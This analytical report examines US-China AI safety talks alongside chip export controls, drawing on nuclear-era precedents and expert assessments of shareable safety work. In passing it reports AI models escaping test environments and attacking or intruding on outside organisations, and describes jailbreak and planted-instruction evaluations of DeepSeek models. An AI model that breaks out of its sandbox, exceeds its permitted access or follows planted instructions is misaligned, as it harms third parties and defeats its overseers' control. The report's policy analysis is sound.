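The South American case has a clearer sequence of events, and it ended in much deeper cooperation. Military governments ruled Brazil throughout the 1970s and Argentina for most of the decade, and each country distrusted the other's nuclear programme. They were also quarrelling over a shared resource, the Paraná River. Brazil and Paraguay planned a huge hydroelectric dam at Itaipu, close to where Argentina wanted to build its own, and the height of one dam would affect the other. Oelsner (2009), in *La Amistad, la Confianza Mutua y la Evolución de la Paz Regional*, writes that both armed forces updated their plans for war.

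Oelsner traces the rapprochement from the end of the river dispute in 1979. Engineers had begun talking to each other five years earlier.

| Date | Nuclear contact | Wider relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | An Argentine engineer shows Brazilian officers around the Atucha I reactor and invites Brazilian technicians to learn about it | Eighth year of the river dispute |
| 1979 | Limited technical contacts continue | Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settle the dispute |
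| 1980 | Agreement to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy | First visit by a Brazilian president in 40 years |
| 1985–86 | Joint declaration on nuclear policy; promise to report nuclear accidents immediately and help each other | Civilians govern both countries and start a programme of economic integration |
| 1987–88 | The presidents visit each other's nuclear sites | Shared positions on trade talks and the crisis in Central America |
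| 1991 | A joint agency to inspect all nuclear activities in both countries | Treaty creating the Mercosur common market |

The first cooperation was limited. The 1974 tour took place while the river dispute was getting worse, and it revealed little, since Atucha I was already under safeguards to stop anyone from diverting its plutonium to weapons. Closer cooperation came only after the dispute was settled. Accident reporting began seven years after the settlement, and the joint agency was created twelve years after it.

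Oelsner divides the process into two phases with different causes. In the first, both governments concluded that rivalry was too damaging. Argentina's generals recognised that Brazil had the stronger economy, and their own country was close to a conflict with Chile. Brazil's generals recognised that Argentina was ahead in nuclear technology, and their own economic model was running out of resources. The Carter administration was pressing both governments over human rights and their nuclear programmes, which gave them a common grievance. Oelsner's doctoral thesis, *Security in Latin America* (2003), likewise concludes that changes in material circumstances began the process and changes in perception followed.

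In the second phase, the two sides developed trust. Oelsner links this to the return of civilian rule, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The generals had only needed to persuade rival factions, business leaders and nuclear scientists, but Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney had to convince voters that the neighbouring country was no longer an enemy. They used public gestures to do this, such as the visits to nuclear sites. Democracy did not start the process, however. *The Hidden Diplomatic History of Argentine-Brazilian Bilateral Integration*, which uses archives and interviews, finds that officials were already discussing integration in 1983 and 1984, when Brazil was still under military rule, but that democracy was essential to completing the negotiations.

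The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* gives more credit to the two presidents, Alfonsín and Sarney, who "took a leap of faith" by trusting each other. Both had reasons for distrust. Argentina had announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and in 1986 the Brazilian press revealed deep shafts at a military site at Cachimbo that appeared to be for nuclear tests. Shared interests explain the 1980 agreement well enough, but they don't fully explain why the presidents drew closer after discoveries that could have restarted the rivalry.

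The change has lasted. The joint agency has operated for 35 years under governments of very different politics. It also helped both countries accept international inspections they had refused.

The United States and China would find this sequence harder to follow. Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other for more than a century, and neither had a nuclear weapon to give up. Foreign suppliers had also pushed the two rivals together by restricting nuclear exports to both, and no outside power can put similar pressure on Washington and Beijing.

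### Turkey, Syria and Iran

Turkey's rapprochement with Syria went further in some respects, then collapsed within months. According to *From conflict to cooperation* (Aras and Karakaya Polat, 2008), Turkish policymakers in the 1990s blamed Syria and Iran for Kurdish separatism and political Islam in Turkey. The accusation against Syria had some basis. Since 1984 Syria had supported the PKK, a Kurdish group fighting the Turkish state, partly to gain leverage in a dispute over water from the Euphrates and Tigris. In October 1998 Turkey massed troops on the border and threatened to attack. Syria expelled the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, and signed a security agreement.

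Aras and Karakaya Polat attribute the later improvement to changes inside Turkey. Its candidacy for the European Union brought democratic reforms, and Turks began to discuss formerly taboo subjects as ordinary politics. Officials then had less need to blame Turkey's neighbours and more freedom in dealing with them. According to *Rationalization of Turkey Iran Relations*, Foreign Minister Ismail Cem had already begun to change policy by approaching the region through trade instead of security. Even Turkey's National Security Council recognised the value of more trade with neighbouring countries.

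A simpler explanation is that the danger had shrunk. FES's *Turkey’s Security Policy* (2004), a briefing from a German political foundation, cites both Turkey's success in putting down the Kurdish insurgency and its prospects of joining the EU. The timing supports this explanation for the start of the rapprochement, because Syria expelled Öcalan a year before the EU accepted Turkey as a candidate. Turkey softened its language after its threat of force had succeeded. Domestic reform better explains why relations later became much closer than the end of the threat required.

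In January 2004 Bashar al-Assad became the first Syrian president to visit Turkey since Syria's independence. *Turkey between Syria and Israel* (Aras, 2008) quotes him as saying that the two countries had moved "from an atmosphere of distrust to trust". Trade between them grew from $797 million in 2006 to $2.3 billion in 2010. In 2009 they abolished visas for each other's citizens and signed more than 50 cooperation protocols.

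In March 2011 Syrians rose up against Assad, and his forces fired on them. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's prime minister, urged Assad to reform, then denounced him and let opposition leaders and army defectors organise in Turkey. Assad called the rebels Turkish-backed terrorists. He withdrew his troops from Kurdish areas near the border and left them to the PKK's Syrian affiliate, which revived the issue behind the 1998 crisis. Relations between Turkey and Syria recovered only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Turkey and Iran supported opposite sides in the Syrian war but kept trading.

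Turkey's friendship with Syria lasted about seven years, or thirteen counting from the 1998 agreement. When it ended, the party that had built it still governed Turkey, and the upheaval was in Syria. An explanation based on only one country's domestic politics is therefore incomplete. The 50 protocols also gave nobody a strong reason to keep meeting after the leaders fell out, whereas Argentina and Brazil had an agency with its own inspectors and a legal duty to use them.

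### What a softer framing can conceal

One risk of relaxing a security framing is that people may stop discussing a danger that still exists. Hansen gives the example of Yugoslavia, whose communist government suppressed discussion of the massacres that Serbian and Croatian forces had committed during the Second World War. In the late 1980s nationalists revived the subject to rally support. Hansen thinks the long silence gave them useful material, though she doesn't think the old hatreds had simply been frozen.

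Relaxing a security framing can also harm people outside the negotiations. Brandt's approach required the West to respect the security interests of governments that jailed their critics. Wæver recognised that this left him open to the charge of defending the status quo. Two governments could similarly protect an AI safety exchange by agreeing never to discuss surveillance or military AI, and the people exposed to those systems would have no say in that agreement.

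Wæver replies that desecuritization is usually, but not always, the better choice. Hansen quotes him as saying that responsibility sometimes requires securitization "in order to block the worst". His example is post-war Europe, which treated a return to its own violent past as the threat. This mobilised governments without making any country the enemy. A warning about losing control of AI could work the same way if both governments accepted it. But Wæver rejects any general rule for deciding when a danger justifies such a warning, so his reply offers officials little guidance.

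Hansen also warns that quiet language does not prove a policy has been relaxed. Institutions can absorb a security framing so fully that nobody needs to repeat it, and it is then harder to undo because there is no public claim to dispute. This could explain why the American chip controls are so strict and their wording so plain. But the theory is harder to test if both alarming speeches and dry regulations count as securitization. Researchers then need some other sign that the process has ended, such as a change in who approves a visit or which licences officials refuse.

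### How much has to be relaxed

The cases suggest that deeper cooperation requires a broader change in relations. Reporting accidents required the least change. Washington and Moscow agreed to report them while each still aimed missiles at the other and CoCom still restricted trade. Argentine engineers opened a reactor to Brazilian officers during a dispute that had both armies planning for war.

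Mutual inspection required a change in the whole relationship. Argentina and Brazil agreed to it only after settling the river dispute, replacing their military governments and beginning to merge their markets. The American warhead safety exchange with Russia also came after the Cold War ended. If this pattern holds for AI, then while the two governments are openly hostile they could share incident reports but could not inspect each other's training runs.

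None of these rivals had to stop treating a supply chain as a security issue before they could cooperate on safety. The nearest parallel is the settlement over sharing the Paraná River, which the governments followed with a formal nuclear agreement seven months later. But the engineers were already cooperating before that settlement, and the superpowers never reached an equivalent one on technology. All three cases come from studies of relationships that improved, so they leave out failed attempts, as the surviving safety exceptions do.

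The terms of an agreement also affected whether it outlasted détente. The 1972 agreements on space and on science and technology ran for five years at a time, so Reagan could end them by letting them expire. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents had no expiry date, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement renewed itself every three years unless one side gave notice. A president would have had to publicly reject a safety measure to end either of those, and none did.

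## The record of US-China AI talks alongside supply-chain controls

Official contact between the United States and China on AI since 2023 has consisted mainly of one day of talks in Geneva, several conversations between presidents or economic officials, and a plan to warn each other of serious incidents. The two countries have no AI equivalent of the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. Since 2023, both governments have also kept adding controls on chips and minerals. If those controls make cooperation harder, talks should have become rarer or narrower after new restrictions, or one side should have called them off.

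| Date | Supply-chain measures | Official contact on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | No AI talks to interrupt |
| August–November 2023 | China requires licences for gallium and germanium; US tightens its chip rules | Both sign the Bletchley Declaration; Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks |
| May 2024 | US announces higher tariffs on Chinese chips and some minerals | First official AI talks, in Geneva, on the same day |
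| November 2024 | No major new measure | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US lists 140 companies and restricts high-bandwidth memory; China bans gallium exports to the US | No second round of talks |
| January–October 2025 | US bans H20 chip sales, then allows them; China adds rare-earth licences and announces wider controls | No AI talks |
| November–December 2025 | Both suspend some controls; Trump allows H200 chip sales | No AI talks |
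| April–May 2026 | China protests against new US restrictions | Trump and Xi discuss an AI dialogue in Beijing |
| July–September 2026 | China protests against further US restrictions | Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI; Trump and Xi agree on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | China extends its rare-earth pause; US limits remote access to chips and lists more companies | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen; no confirmation of a separate AI round |
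| December 2026 | No major new measure by 5 December | Trump and Xi due to meet in Miami |

### From Geneva to the gap of 2025

The US and Chinese governments had not started AI talks when Washington introduced its chip export controls in October 2022, so the controls could not have ended any. Washington tightened them on 17 October 2023. Two weeks later, both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain. On 15 November, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI, so contact grew within a month of the tighter controls.

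Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, a senior foreign ministry official, led a Chinese delegation that included science, industry and internet regulators. American officials said beforehand that their technology policies were not up for negotiation. In the meeting they raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides compared their approaches to AI risk but issued no joint statement. The meeting went ahead even though Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors, electric cars and some minerals the same day.

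The two countries continued to cooperate more loosely at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI. In August, when Jake Sullivan visited Beijing, the two governments discussed a second round of AI talks. That round had not taken place by 16 November, when Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

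Washington issued the December 2024 controls two weeks after that statement, and no official AI talks followed for well over a year. This sequence best fits the pessimistic prediction. But the second round of talks was already months late by then, and Biden had only seven weeks left in office.

China suspended climate talks and several military contacts with the United States in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it suspended arms-control talks in July 2024 to protest American weapons sales to the island. It does not appear to have cancelled an AI meeting over chip controls. If that is right, chip controls have disrupted official contact less than disputes over Taiwan, an issue of territory and military power that China has treated as vital for decades.

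The two governments kept talking in 2025, but no longer about AI safety. He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, and Scott Bessent met for five rounds of trade talks between May and October. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order in his first week, and in February JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A new administration with other priorities is a simpler explanation for the lack of AI safety talks than the chip controls are.

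Security framing might also explain it, since officials who describe AI as a race have little reason to discuss safety with their rival. But the same president resumed talks in 2026 without giving up that language. In September 2026 he wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

The end of 2025 is also a small test of whether controls work as leverage. Washington had allowed some chip sales and both sides had suspended other controls, yet no AI talks followed for months. However, Xi had named AI as a possible area of cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea that October, and their truce there opened the way to the 2026 summits, so the controls may have worked as leverage, but only slowly.

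### How the talks resumed

Two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials expressed "solemn concern" about recent American trade restrictions in a call with Bessent and Jamieson Greer. Both sides also agreed to keep using their trade consultation mechanism, according to the account on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. The visit, from 13 to 15 May, was the first by an American president in almost nine years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described its aim as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability".

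It is less clear how much the presidents agreed on AI. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that the governments had agreed to a new round of safety talks but had announced few details. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) wrote that the two countries discussed an alert system in May but did not formalise it. Fudan University (2026) was hopeful, saying that the meeting had placed AI in a more pragmatic framework. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American and Chinese specialists were more guarded about the new channels for dialogue.

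Both governments had new reasons to worry. Chow links their concern to Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities that the American company Anthropic released in April. Over the summer, AI models repeatedly broke out of companies' test environments. OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations. The German Marshall Fund lists similar incidents involving Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

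This sequence fits the prediction that a shared threat brings rivals together. Contact grew after both countries had seen the same kind of accident, while the trade dispute continued. In late July, Chinese officials again expressed "serious concern" about American restrictions, according to gov.cn, and again agreed to keep talking. But the presidents had also planned a busy year of meetings for the sake of trade, and AI might have reached the agenda without the accidents.

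Some Americans wanted the talks for reasons that had little to do with safety. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that the talks would give Washington a view of China's progress, and that without them it could hardly understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. That argument might persuade a sceptical legislator, but it would also give Chinese specialists a reason to reveal little. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected tighter controls whatever happened.

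Bessent met He in New York on 20 September and afterwards announced that the two countries had established an AI dialogue and that he had proposed a system for them to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas at their Washington summit later that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry continued to call it the China-US AI Dialogue.

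### The incident channel

The channel would let either government quickly tell the other that an AI model from its own country had caused a serious incident. Suppose that AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American military, and a quick message could correct them without revealing how the model worked.

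The message need not contain secrets, so sending it gives neither side much advantage over the other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two governments only have to admit that they share vulnerabilities for the mechanism to work, and don't have to trust each other first. He thought it would need designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents.

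By mid-November the governments had published none of these, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold could be especially hard to agree on. In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether an intrusion with no known victim was serious enough to report.

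They would also have had to learn of it from OpenAI. Lim and Kok point out that the proposal gives private companies no role, although companies are usually the first to know what their models have done. A direct line is also useful only if someone answers it. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon.

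### The round planned for November

Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. On 10 November he outlined a more technical agenda than Geneva's. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share methods for testing AI models and create the alert channel. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing, and that a week later the governments had not announced a separate date.

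On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced its limits on remote access to chips. They took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement he described is far broader than the 2024 nuclear promise, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the nuclear promise, but Voice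 of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find the wider agreement in any written statement from the Shenzhen talks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account contained only a general call to keep AI "always under human control", and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

It is unclear whether the AI round itself took place, and neither government has clearly confirmed it in public. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November and did not report that it had happened. The presidents' own conversation may have served as the November exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, there is no sign that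 specialists in testing AI models took part.

Restrictions also continued. On the day of the column, Caixin reported that Washington had added Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies to its export blacklist. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Over the four years, official contact increased after new restrictions in late 2023 and twice in 2026, and decreased only after December 2024. This is weak evidence against a simple version of the pessimistic prediction, in which controls reduce contact between officials. The governments imposed restrictions so often that almost any meeting would have followed one, and ministries plan summits months ahead. A control might also have made a meeting shorter or less frank without cancelling it, and the public record would not show this.

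### Why trade officials now handle AI

In September 2026 several English-language reports said that the two countries had just held their "first" dialogue on AI. The phrase came from China's commerce ministry, but the reports left out its qualifier. According to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, the ministry said that He and Bessent had held the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The 2024 Geneva meeting took place through a different channel, led by diplomats and security officials.

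The change of channel gave responsibility for AI talks to the officials who negotiate over chips and minerals. A year earlier, Bessent and Greer had called China's rare-earth rules a bazooka and a power grab. Their talks with He in New York also covered tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the 2025 truce. Despite its headline, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) discusses AI only in its last sentence.

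Critics of this arrangement have good reason to think it ties safety to trade. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. When the same officials handle both subjects, either government can offer or withhold safety contact as part of a trade deal. Chinese state media already connect the two. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, the editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (中国日报, 2026), from China Daily's Chinese-language service, supported dialogue on AI risks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports. Economic officials also know little about testing models for dangerous behaviour, so they may settle for statements that need no technical work.

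The trade channel, however, has lasted, while the diplomats' channel produced only one meeting. Bessent and He kept the trade channel going through the tariff war of 2025, and the Chinese protests of April and July 2026 each ended with a promise to use it again. Bessent and He also report directly to their presidents, which matters most in China. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, as saying in October that an official dialogue signals "that kind of green light from the top in China". Without such a signal, a Chinese engineer or regulator may not dare to take part.

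Trade officials also have a motive to protect the AI talks, because a safety agreement is one of the few achievements they can announce when tariff negotiations stall. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the trade talks "robust" but reported no specific results, and he presented the agreement on military AI as a major achievement of the trip. The same motive could lead him to overstate what the presidents agreed to.

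So far the record supports the view that the trade channel sustains AI talks. But the truce has held the whole time AI has been on the agenda, so nobody knows whether the talks would continue if it collapsed. *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, from the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), quotes Bessent as saying in September that relations had regained a good deal of stability since the previous autumn and that he expected this to last. China's pause on its wider rare-earth controls expires on 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the AI dialogue continues anyway, the case for the trade channel will be much stronger.

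### Safety as an argument in the rivalry

While officials were preparing to discuss AI safety, people on both sides were using the subject to accuse each other. On 8 September 2026, twelve days before Bessent met He, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The firms had allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew what the firms were doing. China called the accusation "groundless".

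Distillation is mainly a dispute over intellectual property, but it also affects safety because a copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. The accusation did not stop the New York talks, but it may limit what specialists can discuss, because detailed records of how a model answers dangerous questions help both safety testers and companies trying to copy the model. The governments had expected to discuss safety and intellectual property together. In July, Asia Times described the risks of advanced models and the protection of intellectual property as the leading topics for the September summit.

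American tests of Chinese models have a similar double purpose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

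DeepSeek's engineers could use such findings to make their models safer. But the evaluation also compared the models' cost and performance and measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department also issues the chip controls, concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese company invited to share an unreleased model with the American testers would have to consider that the results might be used to promote its competitors.

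The testers did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download its models. In a study published in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese institute, tested models from both countries for dangerous capabilities. Each side can therefore learn a good deal about the other's released models without any exchange, but not about unreleased ones.

Governments outside the United States and China suspect that safety could become an excuse for withholding technology. At a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this as criticism of American chip controls, or of any rules that would favour a few top models over openly available ones. Pakistan was not a neutral observer, because it is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation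 Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy.

Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his staff when they tried to use the models to defend the company against OpenAI's agents. They turned to an openly available Chinese model instead. Hugging Face promotes open models, so Delangue had an interest in telling the story, but it illustrates how safeguards can block defenders as well as attackers.

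Both governments therefore cite safety in the supply-chain dispute, but they disagree about who should have the chips. Washington treats safety as a reason to keep the controls. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development on safety grounds in a September essay that also warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead. Beijing and its partners treat safety as a shared task that the controls obstruct.

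Trump's public position is another difficulty. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later, before his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same split between the two leaders in Shenzhen. Trump's officials still proposed an incident channel. So far, hostile language seems to have been a bigger obstacle to shared regulation than to contact.

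### What private experts kept doing

Track 2 dialogues continued through most of this period. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has taken part in one on AI and national security for seven years, since about the time Washington put Huawei on its Entity List. According to the Financial Times, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. Washington also tightened its chip rules that October.

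Leading Chinese and Western scientists held the International Dialogues on AI Safety near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. Their Beijing statement proposed specific limits, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Shanghai meeting took place in the middle of the gap in official talks, a few months after the United States had banned sales of the H20 and China had begun requiring licences for rare-earth exports.

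Some Chinese and American experts discussed AI safety in 2025 despite the chip controls, but governments had not decided to take part. The controls may still have affected which experts came and what they felt able to say, which the published statements do not show. The public record also covers only meetings that the organisers were willing to publicise.

Private experts can work through a subject before officials take it up. Participants in the Brookings dialogue had discussed AI in military systems for years before Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement, although this does not prove they influenced it. But private experts cannot promise that a government will answer an alert, nor can they authorise a company to hand over an unpublished test result.

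### Agreements to talk and exchanges of technical work

The four indicators of room for cooperation did not move together.

| Indicator | May–November 2024 | 2025 | September–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Diplomats, security officials and regulators, then presidents | Private experts only | Presidents and economic officials; no specialists named |
| Topics | AI risks in general, then nuclear weapons | None between officials | Incidents and military decisions, with model testing proposed |
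| Technical depth | General views and one principle | None between officials | General principles and an unfinished alert system |
| Survival through a crisis | Met on the day of new tariffs, but held no second round | Lapsed while trade talks continued | Continued after the distillation accusations and new chip limits |

Officials listed more topics in 2026 than in 2024, even though Washington and Beijing had added controls in between. Contact also continued through confrontations that could have ended it. However, the technical depth of the talks barely changed. The governments agreed to talk in November 2023 and again in September 2026, and made promises about human control in 2024 and, by Bessent's account, in 2026. None of this required the two sides' engineers to show each other a test, a result or a fault. Sharing methods for testing models before release would be the first official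 technical exchange on AI between the two countries, and it is the part of the November agenda for which there is the least evidence.

Talks between the two governments had almost no technical depth before the restrictions of December 2024. That depth could hardly fall further, so the effect of the controls is hard to measure where it might matter most. The controls and the language around them may have kept the talks shallow, but ordinary rivalry could have done the same, since each government has military and commercial reasons to hide how its best models work.

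The incident channel will be easier to judge. It requires sharing very little sensitive information and would benefit both sides about equally, so concern about relative gains would not explain a failure to use it. If the presidents keep meeting and their officials still cannot agree on whom to contact, more plausible explanations would be the political damage of dealing with a rival, or neglect.

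## Which AI safety work experts think rivals could share

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026 would take little engineering work from either country. Other safety work would take much more, and several groups of specialists have tried to judge which kinds a government could risk doing with a rival. They mostly agree that written procedures are the safest. They disagree about technical research, including research on how to check that a rival is keeping an agreement. Some think research on these checks carries little risk, but many of the proposed checks involve counting, locating or monitoring AI chips.

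### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues made the most systematic assessment. They are 22 researchers at universities, think tanks and non-profits in North America and Europe. Because official guidance on foreign partners rarely covers which technical subjects are dangerous, they set out four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- General capability gains: the research makes AI systems more powerful everywhere. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful.
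- Gains for the rival: the leading country loses part of its lead, either through the results or through knowledge and equipment it supplies to the project.
- Exposed secrets: the work touches on other sensitive matters. To estimate what an AI cyberattack could do to a country's networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak.
- Openings for harm: a partner plants a hidden flaw in shared software, or misuses shared computers.

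They then judged how far each risk applies to four kinds of safety work.

| Kind of work | General capability gains | Gains for the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
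| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents or rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They are good candidates for sharing because they record what both sides already know. Western developers have published safety frameworks and 17 Chinese companies have signed voluntary commitments, so both sides also have something to compare. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use standards to promote their own interests.

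Verification means checking an existing claim, for instance that a training run used no more than a stated amount of computing power. It usually reveals less than an evaluation, which is done to learn something new about a model. The parties can also agree in advance on what a check may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Engineers may still have to explain sensitive hardware, and a partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Developing the system in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the risk of such faked compliance.

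Evaluations are riskier because testers need techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and developers can use the same techniques to improve it. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some models. Infrastructure, such as shared computers and research software, has so many uses that a partner could easily divert it to other purposes.

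The ratings are the judgement of informed people. Bucknall and colleagues did not count past leaks or weigh the benefits of each kind of work, and they do not claim to have found the best areas for cooperation. None of them works at a Chinese institution, and the Chinese government might rank the risks differently. It might worry less about losing a lead in AI and more about hidden flaws in American equipment.

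### RAND's narrower list

In January 2025, RAND was more cautious, suggesting that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk-management procedures and incident reporting. American officials could learn from such talks, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

RAND objects to technical work mainly because safety research often has other uses. A developer can use a test of a model's hacking ability to train the model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. By that reasoning, American chip controls make some safety research more sensitive, because they raise the value of any method that saves computing power.

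RAND also worries that safer AI might encourage China to use it in weapons or other critical systems. This objection applies to any safety measure that works, and RAND accepts that some non-technical talks could have the same effect. It also accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques themselves, though it thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

The same commentary warns that later cooperation may depend on contact between specialists now, and cites the coded locks on nuclear weapons as an example. But Ding says the locks were simple enough to share without such contact, and that only complex technology required it. If AI is similar, meetings about reporting rules would mainly prepare the two countries to share what they could share anyway. Engineers would still have no practice in discussing a model's faults without revealing its design.

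Rivals could get that practice by studying why evaluations give unreliable results. For example, a model may score well on a test because its training data included the questions. Bucknall and colleagues think such research is unlikely to leak much about current systems. American and Chinese testers both face this problem and could study it on older models that anyone can download. But the nuclear evidence for building contacts early comes mainly from the Russian exchange, so the case is plausible but not proven.

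### Incident notices and joint biological tests

The risks depend heavily on how a project is designed. Two proposals near opposite ends of the range of risk are a system for notifying the other government of AI incidents and joint tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Risk | Incident notices | Joint biological-weapons tests |
|---|---|---|
| General capability gains | Almost none | Small, if developers start competing on the test |
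| Gains for the rival | Small, unless the notice explains how the model did it | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability |
| Exposed secrets | Software flaws that nobody has repaired yet | Weapons knowledge in the questions and answers |
| Openings for harm | A false notice could pass off an attack as an accident | Access to an unreleased model |

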